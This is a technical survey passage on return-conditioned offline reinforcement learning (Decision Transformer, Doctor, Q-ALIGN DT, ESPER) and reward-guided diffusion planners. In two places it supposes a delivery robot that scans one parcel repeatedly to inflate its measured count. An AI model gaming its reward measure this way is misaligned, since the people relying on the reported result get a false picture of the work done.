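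The type of condition made a much larger difference. In mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, the same network averaged 25.6 when conditioned on return and 53.5 when conditioned on the goal's location. In a simulated kitchen, the figures were 1.0 and 54.0. Emmons and colleagues suggest that the spatial information in a goal helps the network generalize. The comparison somewhat favors goals, since it assumes the user knows how the reward depends on the goal.

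The Trajectory Transformer, which a group led by Michael Janner introduced in 2021, uses a similar sequence model to search for plans. As Chen and colleagues note, it also predicts states and returns. It can therefore extend several partial plans at once and keep those with the highest predicted return. Because the search maximizes predicted return, it is more likely to select plans whose return the model overestimates. The Decision Transformer instead receives a single requested return and outputs one action, without comparing plans.

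### The first plots of requested against achieved return

Chen and colleagues varied the requested return over a wide range and plotted the average return the Decision Transformer earned. The two were highly correlated on every task. On Pong and two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker, the earned return matched the requested return almost perfectly. On some Atari games, such as Seaquest, the model earned more than the best episode in the data when a higher return was requested. Seaquest had plenty of room for such improvement, since the Decision Transformer scored only 2.5 there on a scale where a professional gamer scores 100. Chen and colleagues therefore say only that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

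Emmons and colleagues found much coarser control with their simpler network. Their "medium-expert" Walker data combined episodes from a half-trained policy and an expert. Requesting a return of 100 produced about 70, while requesting 110 produced about 105. The achieved returns clustered at the two levels in the data, with nothing in between. *Implicit Offline Reinforcement Learning via Supervised Learning* (2022) reports better interpolation from networks that rate candidate actions instead of outputting one directly, though in an environment with simple linear dynamics.

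Models do not reliably achieve the return they are asked for, so developers have tuned the requested value. Emmons and colleagues chose targets between 40 and 110, depending on the dataset. Such tuning requires trials in the environment, which offline reinforcement learning is supposed to avoid.

All of these comparisons use the measured return, so a delivery robot that is asked to deliver 10 parcels and instead scans one parcel ten times has an error of zero.

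### Weak attention to the request

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, tracked the return-to-go during episodes. It should end at zero if the planner hits its target. On data from Ant, a four-legged robot, the Decision Transformer's return-to-go fell in a nearly straight line to far below zero for every target, so the planner earned much more than the user had requested and did not slow down as it approached the target. In the model's first attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, the return tokens received far less weight than the state tokens. Attention weights alone are weak evidence of what a network uses, but here they fit the behavior.

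The training loss helps explain why these models neglect the requested return. Suppose an environment is predictable, its episodes last 1,000 steps, and their returns fall into 100 equally common levels. Knowing the return provides log 100, or 4.6 nats, of information about the whole sequence of actions, which is less than 0.005 nats per step. A network that sees the whole history but ignores the request therefore has almost the lowest possible loss. The history may also substitute for the request. Chen and colleagues suggest that a long context lets the transformer identify which policy produced the episode. In training, that would help it predict the next action without the return, but at run time the history consists of the planner's own actions.

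Tanaka and colleagues removed the return tokens from the main sequence and fed the returns into the network in two other ways. One is an attention layer that can attend only to returns. The other uses the return-to-go at each step to rescale and shift that step's state and action vectors. The rescaling contributed more. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the full model had 0.36 times the Decision Transformer's error. The ratio rose to 0.59 without the returns-only attention layer and to 0.93 without the rescaling.

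For each dataset, the error is the average absolute difference between requested and achieved return over seven evenly spaced requests, from the bottom 5% of the data to the top 5%. Returns are scaled so that the lowest request is 0 and the highest is 100. A planner that ignored the request and always earned 50 would have an error of 28.6. Over the 12 robot datasets, the Decision Transformer's error averages 19.5 and the new model's 10.8. Over four Atari games, the averages are 67 and 21. The Decision Transformer's Atari average is high mostly because of Qbert, where its error of 184 exceeded the whole range of requests.

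The improvement varied by dataset. On HalfCheetah with "medium" data, which come from a single half-trained policy, the error barely fell, from 36.9 to 36.3, and stayed higher than the error from always earning 50. On HalfCheetah with "medium-replay" data, which cover everything an agent did while training up to that level, the error fell from 7.2 to 1.8.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, published in January, show that most return tokens are redundant anyway. The difference between two successive returns-to-go is the reward received in between:

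R̂ₜ₋₁ − R̂ₜ = rₜ₋₁

The older return tokens therefore add only information about past rewards to what the latest token provides. In the standard model of a partly observed environment, past rewards reveal nothing about the current state that past observations and actions don't. Only the latest return-to-go carries information about the desired future. Wang and colleagues note an exception for environments where rewards reveal something that the observations do not.

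Hiding the older return tokens raised the normalized return by an average of only 0.4 points over nine datasets. Wang and colleagues gained 7.7 points by removing all the returns from the sequence and using the latest one to rescale and shift the transformer's output. On Hopper with medium data, the normalized return rose from 68.3 to 99.4. How the request enters the network seems to matter more than how many times it appears, as Srivastava and colleagues had found with their multiplied commands. But Wang and colleagues measured only the return the planner earned, so the gain is not evidence that the planner follows requests more closely.

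### Checking actions against a value estimate

Another repair is to check candidate actions before executing one. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Doctor, a planner that combines a return-conditioned generator with a verifier, which estimates the return that will follow an action. At each step, Doctor draws N target returns close to the requested one, generates an action for each, and executes the action whose estimated return is closest to the requested return.

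For a single decision, the chosen action's true value is at most ρ + 2ε from the request, where ε is the verifier's largest possible error on any candidate and ρ is the distance between the request and the closest candidate's true value. The verifier's estimate for that closest candidate is at most ρ + ε from the request. The chosen action's estimate is at least as close, and its true value can differ from that estimate by another ε. Adding candidates can reduce ρ but not ε. The bound does not cover whole episodes, where errors and chance events can accumulate, and Pei and colleagues expect closer tracking there only as a trend.

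In Pei and colleagues' tests with medium data, removing Doctor's verification step raised the average absolute error from 16.2 to 26.2 on HalfCheetah, from 10.4 to 12.9 on Hopper and from 12.0 to 28.6 on Walker. The Hopper difference is within the spread between training runs. They also deleted the best episodes from the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker, so that high returns were rare or missing. In these thinly covered regions, the Decision Transformer often strayed from the requested return, while Doctor stayed closest to it.

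They also used EpiCare, a simulation of patients in long-term treatment, and requested 40% or 80% of the highest return in the data. The Decision Transformer behaved almost the same for both requests and differed little from plain imitation. Compared with plain imitation, Doctor increased the clinical return by 22% at the lower target and 65% at the higher one, and reduced adverse events by 52% and 40% respectively. The lower target therefore gave a more cautious treatment policy, which is what a clinician lowering the target would want.

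### Making higher requests mean better actions

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, use a value estimate during training instead. Their method, Q-ALIGN DT, shifts the requested return by a random amount and compares the actions the network outputs before and after the shift. The loss includes a penalty when the requested return and the action's estimated value move in opposite directions. The penalty enforces only the order of the actions, because value estimates learned from fixed data often have the wrong magnitude.

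The theory behind this suggests only a modest improvement. With ten possible requests and ten actions of different value, there are ten billion ways to assign an action to each request in a given state. Only 92,378 of them never assign a worse action to a higher request. Yang and Zhang rely on an earlier bound on the gap between request and result. This bound grows with the fourth root of the logarithm of the number of policies, so restricting the example to those 92,378 assignments would reduce it by only about 16%.

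The measured improvement was much larger. Over nine datasets, the root-mean-square difference between requested and achieved normalized return averaged 9.0 for Q-ALIGN DT, 18.6 for the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer and 21.4 for the original Decision Transformer. Yang and Zhang requested returns across the benchmark's range in steps of 100 points and ran 30 episodes for each. Their figures are not comparable with those of Tanaka and colleagues, who requested a different range of returns and used the average absolute error, which gives less weight to large misses.

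Two other methods that push a Decision Transformer toward high-value actions, QT and QCS, had errors of 34.2 and 32.8. Both earn considerably more return than the original Decision Transformer when the requested return is high, but they also tend to earn more when it is low, so a high benchmark score is not evidence that a method can match the requested return.

Yang and Zhang also tested whether the models had learned to link the requested return to physical behavior. They trained the models on ordinary HalfCheetah data, where running faster earns more. They then had them run at particular speeds by converting each speed into a requested return. On this task, where returns closer to zero are better, Q-ALIGN DT averaged −142 and the Decision Transformer averaged −765. A model trained on the speed task itself and given short expert examples reached −39.

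### Three ways to miss

A planner can miss the requested return in different ways that an average error doesn't distinguish. It may ignore the request, follow it only up to the best return it can produce, or perform worse when asked for a high return than for a moderate one. The HalfCheetah results show all three, if Yang and Zhang's requests ran evenly from about 0 to 100 on the normalized scale. The last column of the table gives the error of an imaginary planner that matches every request up to Q-ALIGN DT's best result and achieves that same result for any higher request.

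| HalfCheetah data | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned DT | Q-ALIGN DT | Exact up to Q-ALIGN DT's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 30.9 | 50.2 | 17.8 | 16.2 |
| Medium | 29.2 | 25.2 | 12.4 | 11.8 |
| Medium-expert | 19.8 | 17.6 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

On medium data, the Decision Transformer's return appears not to depend on the requested return. Its best normalized return is 42.6. A planner that always achieved 42.6 would have an error of 29.8, and one that matched requests exactly up to 42.6 would have an error of 25.1. The measured error is 29.2, which is close to the first figure. Tanaka and colleagues found a large error within the range of the same data, which supports this reading.

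On medium-replay data, the same calculation gives 31.8 if the model ignores the request and 29.1 if it follows the request up to a ceiling. The measured 30.9 lies between the two, so it doesn't show which the model does. Yang and Zhang describe the model as almost insensitive to requests on HalfCheetah. But Tanaka and colleagues measured an error of only 7.2 within the range of the medium-replay data, and Chen and colleagues found a nearly perfect match between requested and achieved returns. The model probably follows requests within the range of the data and levels off above it.

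Leveling off is the mildest of the three failures, because a user who asks for too much still gets about the best the planner can do. It also accounts for most of Q-ALIGN DT's remaining error on HalfCheetah, as the last two columns show. The return at which a planner levels off can be higher than the typical return in the data: Q-ALIGN DT reached 65.3 on medium data, compared with about 43 for plain imitation.

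The most serious failure seems to be that of the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer, which had an error of 50.2 on medium-replay data. Its best normalized return there is about 41, and always earning 41 would give an error of only 30, so it must have earned far less than 41 on many of the high requests. Yet Tanaka and colleagues found it very accurate within the range of the data, with an error of 1.8. The most likely explanation is that a network built to respond strongly to the request also responds strongly to requests unlike any in its training, although the two groups trained their models separately and a difference in setup could contribute.

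Bai, Chen and colleagues, in *Rebalancing Return Coverage for Conditional Sequence Modeling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attribute poor results at high requested returns to the scarcity of high-return episodes. Their upper bound on how far a planner falls short of the best policy contains terms that grow as 1/α, where α is the probability of the requested return in the data. They therefore give high-return episodes extra weight in training. With unlimited data, this would hardly change the policy, which is already conditioned on the return, so the benefit must come from a better fit where examples are few. On three locomotion tasks, a variant trained on extra copies of these episodes averaged 103.7, against 100.6 for the Decision Transformer. That variant also sampled its actions from a learned distribution, so the copies may not explain the whole gain.

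Doctor and Q-ALIGN DT avoid erratic behavior at extreme requests by choosing actions with the highest estimated value. If a request exceeds the estimated value of every candidate, Doctor executes the candidate with the highest estimate because it is closest to the request. Yang and Zhang prove that, with data covering all actions, their policy approaches the action with the highest estimated value as the request grows without limit. Chen and colleagues left out the usual safeguards because their model never optimizes a learned function, but these planners do, so that reason doesn't apply to them. If the delivery robot's value estimate came from the scanner's counts, a robot asked for 20 parcels would favor scanning one parcel repeatedly. Doctor has some protection because it can choose only among actions that its generator has proposed.

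## When conditioning on a high return yields good decisions

Even a network that matched its data perfectly could choose badly when asked for a high return. Return conditioning relies on a short argument:

1. The recorded episodes that earned a high return mostly took certain actions.
2. Those actions therefore bring high returns.
3. A planner that takes them will earn a high return too.

In a deterministic environment, the argument holds because a sequence of actions that earned 10 points once will earn 10 points again. When chance is involved, high returns can follow actions that don't usually produce them. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, and conditioning on the return reweights the whole product. This favors both helpful actions and lucky responses from the environment, but the planner can repeat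 only the actions and "cannot re-create the luck" by imitation (Russo, 2026, *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*).

*You Can't Count on Luck*, by Paster, McIlraith and Ba, illustrates the failure with a gambling game. The data contain three actions in equal numbers. One always returns 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average, and one of them returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A third of the episodes that earned exactly 1 took this gamble, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 also takes it a third of the time. The model's average return is −0.17, although the safe action guarantees 1.

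### How much chance the method tolerates

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved a bound on this kind of loss. They assume unlimited data, a perfect fit, H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, along with three conditions:

- Return coverage: from every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes earn the requested return.
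- Near-determinism: every action in every state has one usual result, and anything else happens with probability at most ε.
- A consistent target: after each step, the planner subtracts the reward from the requested return, as the Decision Transformer does.

The average return then falls short of the request by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H²

Over H steps, something unusual happens in at most a fraction εH of the recorded episodes. Even if all of these earned the requested return, they make up at most εH/α of the episodes that did. Each can distort the planner's estimate of the return by at most H, the largest possible return, which gives the main term, εH²/α. The remaining 2εH² allows for unusual events while the planner is running. Conditioning can make lucky episodes more frequent by at most a factor of 1/α, just as a quantilizer can increase expected hidden harm by at most a factor of 1/q.

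With 10 steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. With α = 0.01, the bound is 10.2, which is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible return. Requesting a higher return therefore requires a more predictable environment for the same guarantee. If ε is zero and the data cover the best achievable return, a planner that requests that return acts optimally.

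Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give an example in which no choice of target avoids a large loss. There is one decision between two actions. The better action pays 1 with probability 1 − ε, but the earlier policy tried it only with probability ε. The worse action pays 1 with probability ε. With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 episodes, the expected counts are:

| Action | Chance of earning 1 | Episodes | Successes |
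|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0.99 | 100 | 99 |
| Worse | 0.01 | 9,900 | 99 |

Each action produced half of the successes, so a planner conditioned on success picks the better action only half the time. Its average return is 0.5, whereas always picking the better action would average 0.99. The only other return in the data is 0, and conditioning on that almost always selects the worse action. More data would not change these proportions. The bound allows the average return to fall 0.525 short of the requested 1, and it actually falls 0.5 short, so the bound can't be made much tighter in this example.

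Both actions are 99% predictable, but successes make up only 2% of the data, so accidents that happen 1% of the time can account for half of them. The example also makes the good action rarer as accidents become rarer. If the data policy stays fixed while ε shrinks, α does not approach zero and the bound goes to zero. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) proves a related result for agents that retrain on their own episodes. Their policies and values are continuous at deterministic environments, so sufficiently small randomness changes them only slightly.

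Dynamic programming, the basis of most conventional offline methods, gets the example right. It computes the value Q of an action from the value V of the states that may follow:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over the actions a

This averages over chance and maximizes only over actions. In the example it compares 0.99 with 0.01 and always picks the better action. The 100 trials in the data are plenty to tell the two apart.

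### When a higher target makes decisions worse

Conditioning did raise the success rate in that example, from about 2% to 50%. Russo proves that if success is all or nothing, exact conditioning never lowers the success rate. For a single decision the proof is short. Let Q(a) be the success rate of action a and V the average success rate in the data. Conditioning multiplies the probability of each action by Q(a)/V, so the new success rate is the average of Q² divided by V, or

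V + (variance of Q across actions) / V

Conditioning on success can't lower the expected success rate, because the gain equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by their mean, and a variance can't be negative. But the gain is tiny if the actions' success rates differ little. With two equally common actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, while always choosing the better action would give 50.5%.

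The guarantee applies only to the success criterion, so conditioning on a high return threshold can make success more likely while lowering the average return. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between an action that pays 100 with probability 0.01 and one that always pays 10. If the data contain both equally often, the average return is 5.5. A planner conditioned on a return of 100 always takes the gamble and averages 1.

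Moderately high thresholds can still help. Russo considers 100 options, of which 99 average 0.5 but tend to return close to 0 or 1, and one stays close to its average of 0.9. Conditioning picks out the reliable option well over a range of moderate to high thresholds. At very high thresholds it favors the volatile options, and the average return falls below that of the data. Russo also defines a success label that preserves the original objective, by scaling returns to between 0 and 1 and counting each episode as a success with probability equal to its scaled return. In the choice between a gamble on 100 and a sure 10, the gamble then counts as a success 1% of the time and the sure payment 10% of the time. A planner conditioned on success picks the sure payment 10 times out of 11 and averages about 9.2.

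Repeated selection has a related flaw, which *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) identified before return-conditioned transformers existed. The cross-entropy method samples solutions, evaluates them, refocuses on a top percentage, and repeats. When the evaluations are noisy, it optimizes a quantile of the results rather than their average. In the same example, keeping the top 10% divides the gamble's share by ten each round, because the gamble pays off too rarely to fill the top 10%. Keeping the top 0.5% leaves only the gamble after one round. An agent that retrains on its own best episodes, as in Marks's percentile proposal, faces the same problem even if the measured return is exact. The paper also presents a variant, Proportional CE, that optimizes the average.

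### Good pieces in different episodes

Return conditioning can also fail in deterministic environments. Suppose some recorded episodes start at A. Half of them reach a junction B and take the wrong turn there, and all the episodes from A earn 0. Other episodes start at C, pass through B, take the correct turn and earn 1. The data contain every step of a successful route from A, but no episode from A earned 1. Conditioning on a return of 1 is therefore undefined at A, and a policy conditioned on 0 reaches B only half the time and then takes the wrong turn.

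Joining parts of different episodes in this way is called stitching, and dynamic programming does it naturally. It gives B a value of 1, because turning right there earns 1, and passes that value back to A. Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who came up with this counterexample, conclude that return conditioning can't stitch in general, even with unlimited data.

The Decision Transformer did join pieces of different walks in the 20-node graph. But those were random walks, whose next step from a node didn't depend on where they had started, so every combination of pieces had some probability in the prior. In the counterexample, the combination that leads from A to the goal has zero probability, so exact conditioning can't produce it, although a network might happen to generalize to it.

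Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a point moving around a wall. In an easy dataset, all the episodes from the start led toward the region where other episodes reached the goal. The simple network of Emmons and colleagues did almost as well as dynamic programming, apparently by imitating the data until it reached states where conditioning on a high return led it to the goal. The Decision Transformer failed completely. Its input included the whole history, and no recorded episode with that history had turned toward the goal. When they added episodes that led from the start in a different direction, the simple network also failed, and one of the two dynamic programming methods failed, at least in part, to stitch episodes together.

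A combination that has some probability in the prior may still be too rare to learn from. In another of their examples, an agent first chooses between two branches. On the good branch, one action earns a point, and the data policy takes it 10% of the time. On the poor branch, the corresponding action earns half a point, and the policy takes it 50% of the time. An episode can earn k points through k of the 10% actions on the good branch, with probability (1/10)ᵏ, or through 2k of the 50% actions on the poor branch, with probability (1/4)ᵏ. Conditioning on a return of 5 points therefore favors the poor branch by a factor of about 100.

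Conditioning selects the good branch only if the requested return is above H/2, which the poor branch can't reach. With 20 steps, fewer than one recorded episode in ten billion earns that much, and the number of episodes needed grows tenfold with every two extra steps. Dynamic programming needs only enough examples of each individual step, however long the episode is.

The same effect appeared in a simulated task. The data came from a random walk that drifted toward one corner, and the goal was in the center, surrounded by a ring that carried a penalty. Walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so they had negative returns. The return-conditioned planners never achieved a positive return. They did well when the reward instead rose smoothly toward the goal, though not as well as IQL, a dynamic programming method that avoids evaluating actions outside the data.

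### What dynamic programming requires

These comparisons assume that dynamic programming finds accurate values. When it uses a neural network, it updates each value partly from the network's own estimates of later values, which can make training unstable. Its guarantees also require a class of functions that can represent the result of each of these updates, a condition that is harder to interpret than the usual requirement that a network fit its data.

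The practical results are therefore mixed. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that dynamic programming did far better than return conditioning in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to combine parts of different episodes to cross a maze. The Decision Transformer did better with only 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, but dynamic programming's performance recovered with 5,000 expert demonstrations of the same task.

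Long delays before a reward also favor conditioning. *ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) moved all the reward in four robot datasets to the end of the episode. The Decision Transformer averaged a normalized return of 88.0, compared with 62.7 for IQL and 13.4 for conservative Q-learning. When all the reward comes at the end, the return-to-go at every step is the episode's total, so even the first action's label reflects the final result. Dynamic programming instead has to pass the reward back through hundreds of estimates.

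### Conditions that leave out luck

Several methods keep the conditioned generator but replace the return with a condition that depends less on luck. Paster and colleagues prove when a target is reliably achievable: exactly when knowing that an episode met the target does not change the probabilities of the environment's responses. Winning a gamble fails this test. Having chosen to gamble passes it. Their method, ESPER, searches for conditions that pass:

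1. One network sorts the episodes into clusters. Its training favors clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes clusters that help a second network predict the environment's next state.
2. Another network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. A Decision Transformer trains on these averages instead of the episodes' own returns.

In the two-action example, ideal clusters would separate the two actions, with average returns of 0.99 and 0.01. A request for 0.99 would then produce the better action every time.

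Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the gambling game, on Connect Four against an opponent with a 20% chance of never using the rightmost column, and on a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048. The best possible average return is 1 in all three games.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
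| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's text gives the Decision Transformer only 0.2 in Connect Four, but ESPER beats both figures reported for it. ESPER's achieved returns also matched the requested returns much more closely. Training on all 5 million steps instead of 5% of them did not help the Decision Transformer, as the theory predicts when the error comes from luck rather than too little data.

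ESPER assumes that a network can learn the environment's dynamics well enough to detect luck, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings. Yang and colleagues point out that ESPER checks for luck in the next state but not in the reward. It can also fail to distinguish two behaviors whose clusters have the same average return.

Yang and colleagues' method, Dichotomy of Control, conditions on a learned code z that summarizes the future of an episode. Training requires z to have zero mutual information with each reward and next state, given the history and the current action, so z can contain information about the agent's future actions but not about random outcomes. At run time, the planner samples many codes, estimates the average return of each, and uses the one with the highest estimate. They prove that this estimate equals the planner's true average return if the constraint holds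 exactly, the networks have no errors, and the rewards and transitions in the data match those of the environment.

In a version of the two-action example with 1,000 samples, return conditioning and imitation of the successful episodes both chose between the actions at random, while Dichotomy of Control was close to optimal. On a slippery frozen lake, all the methods performed similarly when the data were good. When the data were poor, the Decision Transformer barely improved on imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still learned a reasonable policy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Dichotomy of Control does not solve stitching. It also picks the code with the highest estimated return, so errors in those estimates can lead to poor choices. The theorem assumes there are no such errors.

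Gao and colleagues' method, ACT, uses dynamic programming to learn Q and V from the data. It labels each recorded action with its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how far the action's expected return exceeds the state's value. A transformer then learns to produce actions for a given advantage, and a second network chooses which advantage to request in each state, close to the highest in the data for that state. Q averages over what may happen next, so a lucky result does not give a bad action a high label. ACT can also stitch together good parts of different episodes, because dynamic programming passes values from one episode to another.

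ACT created the winning tile in 2048 every time, and it beat the Decision Transformer on robots with random noise added to their actions. When all the reward came at the end of the episode, ACT averaged 81.7, below the Decision Transformer's 88.0. For that test, Gao and colleagues used a form of the advantage that is close to the ordinary return-to-go, which gives up some of the protection against luck. ACT also depends on accurate value estimates, which return conditioning was meant to avoid. The robot policy *π\*0.6* is conditioned on a similar signal.

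### Actions as evidence about hidden facts

Luck affects the return after an action, but a model can also draw a false conclusion about what was true before the action. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records omit what the expert knew.

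As a prediction about the expert, "whichever box is opened will contain the prize" is correct. But when the model picks a box at random and treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain of finding the prize. The true probability is one half. In the notation of causal inference,

P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2

where do(a) means that something outside the recorded process set the action. Ortega and colleagues' rule is that a model should update on the results of its own actions but not on the fact that it took them.

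They demonstrate the difference with five slot machines. The best machine pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies the odds that machine 3 is best, relative to any other machine, by 6. The loss divides those odds by 3, so the model becomes more confident in machine 3 despite the loss. In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, this model settled mostly on a wrong machine. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it explored more and moved toward the best machine.

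A requested return creates the same problem, because a high return in the recorded process is evidence about hidden facts, such as an easy task or a well-informed expert. A user's request for a high return is not evidence about the current task, but the model conditions on it as though it were. Ortega and colleagues conclude that goal-conditioned planning does not work in general.

Dynamic programming does not fix this. In the expert's records, both boxes have an average return of 1, so value estimates from those records are also wrong. Dichotomy of Control's guarantee does not apply either, because the boxes yield a reward more often in the data than they will for the planner. Ortega and colleagues remedy this by letting the model act during training and having the expert show what it would have done in the same situation. A fixed dataset, however large, cannot correct the problem without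 assumptions about the hidden facts. The problem disappears if the model can observe everything that influenced the expert, and it is small if the observations reveal most of it.

### Chance in recent planners

The theoretical limits still apply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists near-determinism and data coverage among the requirements of return conditioning that dynamic programming does not share. In games, a high return may also reflect luck if the opponent played badly. One earlier fix is to condition on the return against a worst-case opponent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that this return is accurate only if the game has no random transitions.

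A diffusion planner generates future states together with actions, so steering it toward high return can change its predictions about the environment as well as its choices. *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* (2026) also steers the planner toward transitions that agree with a learned model of the environment. This should discourage plans that depend on unlikely events, if the learned model gives those events a low probability. An and Zhou combine a diffusion planner with a policy that favors actions of high estimated value, and the combination outperforms either alone on AntMaze. But the AntMaze tasks have no random transitions, so this result provides little evidence about whether the combination avoids plans that depend on luck.

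Two other methods use the whole distribution of returns. *RS-Diffuser* (2026) predicts a set of quantiles for a plan's return, so it can steer by the average of the worst outcomes instead of the overall average. This helps when a plan's return is uncertain, but a plan that already includes a lucky future state may still look safe. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) steers a diffusion model toward low returns so that a policy can train on unlucky outcomes in advance.

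## Steering a diffusion planner with reward gradients

The gradient of a separate function can steer a diffusion planner toward a target after training, whereas a return-conditioned model learns to use its condition during training. The method comes from image generation, where the function is a classifier and the target is a class, such as a breed of dog.

### From Bayes' rule to a push

Let x be an image and y a class. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule gives

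log p(x | y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x) − log p(y)

The last term does not depend on x, so it drops out of the gradient:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

An ordinary diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, and a classifier supplies the second. Earlier papers had tried this on a small scale. Dhariwal and Nichol made it a standard technique, which they called classifier guidance, in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021).

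The formula has to hold at every noise level, because the sampler starts from pure noise. For a noisy image x, p(y | x) is the probability that the clean image behind it belongs to class y. With 1,000 equally common classes and an input that is almost pure noise, this probability should be about 1 in 1,000 for each class. Training a classifier only on clean images doesn't teach it to predict this, so Dhariwal and Nichol trained theirs on images noised in the same way as the diffusion model's.

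*Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) reports that classifiers not trained on noisy images lose accuracy on them and that their gradients become unstable. Applying the classifier to the diffusion model's estimate of the clean image restores much of the accuracy and steadies the gradients, though not to the level of a robust classifier. This method also uses far more memory, because the gradient has to pass back through the diffusion model at each step.

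In practice, the push is a shift in the average of a Gaussian. Each denoising step draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Conditioning on y multiplies this density by p(y | x). If log p(y | x) is nearly a straight line across the width of the Gaussian, with slope g at μ, then the log of the product is

−½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) + g·(x − μ) = −½(x − μ − Σg)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ − Σg) + constant

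This is a Gaussian with mean μ + Σg and the same covariance. The approximation improves with more steps because each Gaussian becomes narrower.

### Control as inference

A planner has a reward rather than a class. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes how to turn one into the other by inventing a yes-or-no variable Oₜ, which means "step t was optimal", and giving it the probability

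P(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ))

The variable plays the same role as the judge in Korbak and colleagues' interpretation of the tilt, and subtracting the highest possible reward again keeps the probability from exceeding 1. Conditioning on every step being optimal multiplies the probabilities:

p(τ | O₁ = … = O_T = 1) ∝ p(τ) · exp(r₁ + … + r_T)

This is the exponential tilt with λ = 1, and dividing the rewards by a temperature gives other values of λ. The variable O doesn't correspond to anything in the environment. It is useful because log P(O | τ) is the return, so guidance needs the gradient of the return.

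Like conditioning on a high return, conditioning on optimality favors lucky outcomes, as Levine also shows. Suppose one action always gives a reward of −1, while another gives 0 or −10 with equal probability. The probability of being "optimal" is e⁻¹, or 0.37, for the first and ½(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or 0.50, for the second. If both are equally common in the prior, the risky action has a 58% probability after conditioning, although its average reward is −5. Levine corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and changing only the policy, which reduces the risky action's probability to about 2%.

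### Diffuser step by step

Janner and colleagues applied these ideas in Diffuser, on the assumption that the environment is deterministic. If J is the network that predicts a noisy plan's return, Diffuser acts in the following loop:

1. Observe the current state s, and fill the whole table of future states and actions with Gaussian noise.
2. Use the denoising network to compute μ, the mean of the next, slightly cleaner plan.
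3. Compute ∇J(μ), the change in predicted return per small change in each entry of the table.
4. Draw a new plan from a Gaussian with mean μ + w·Σ·∇J(μ) and covariance Σ.
5. Overwrite the first state in the plan with s.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise remains. Janner and colleagues used 20 rounds for walking robots and 100 for stacking blocks.
7. Execute the first action, observe the new state, and start again.

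The reward changes the plan most while the plan is still noisy, because Σ multiplies the gradient. The gradient acts on predicted states as well as actions. It can raise the predicted return by increasing the speed in the plan, and the denoising network then has to generate actions that would produce that speed.

Janner and colleagues set w to 0.1 for all tasks except one robot dataset, where they used 0.0001. Planning from scratch before every action is slow, so they also tried adding a little noise to the previous plan and denoising it. On one walking task, this took a tenth of the denoising steps and reduced performance only slightly.

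### Goals as fixed entries

Step 5 is an example of inpainting, and fixing the last state in the same way sets a goal. In terms of Bayes' rule, inpainting multiplies the prior by a function that is zero for every plan whose fixed entries differ from the requested values.

A reward gradient only makes higher returns more likely, by an amount that depends on w. Fixing an entry in the table enforces its value exactly, without a second network or a weight. But the user must be able to state the goal as particular values, which is possible for "finish at this location" but not for "run as fast as possible."

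Fixing the entry also does not guarantee that the rest of the plan is feasible. In *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2023) show maze plans from Diffuser that start and end in the right places but pass through walls. They detect such plans by adding noise, removing it with the diffusion model, and measuring the distance between the restored plan and the original. This distance tends to be larger for plans that cross walls.

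Diffuser can also join pieces of different recorded trajectories. After training on only straight-line movements, it produced V-shaped routes by combining two lines where they crossed. Each denoising step processes only neighboring columns together, so the network learns which short stretches are plausible, and repeated steps make those stretches fit together. Exact conditioning can't join trajectories this way, so the new routes must come from the network's generalization.

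### Results in 2022

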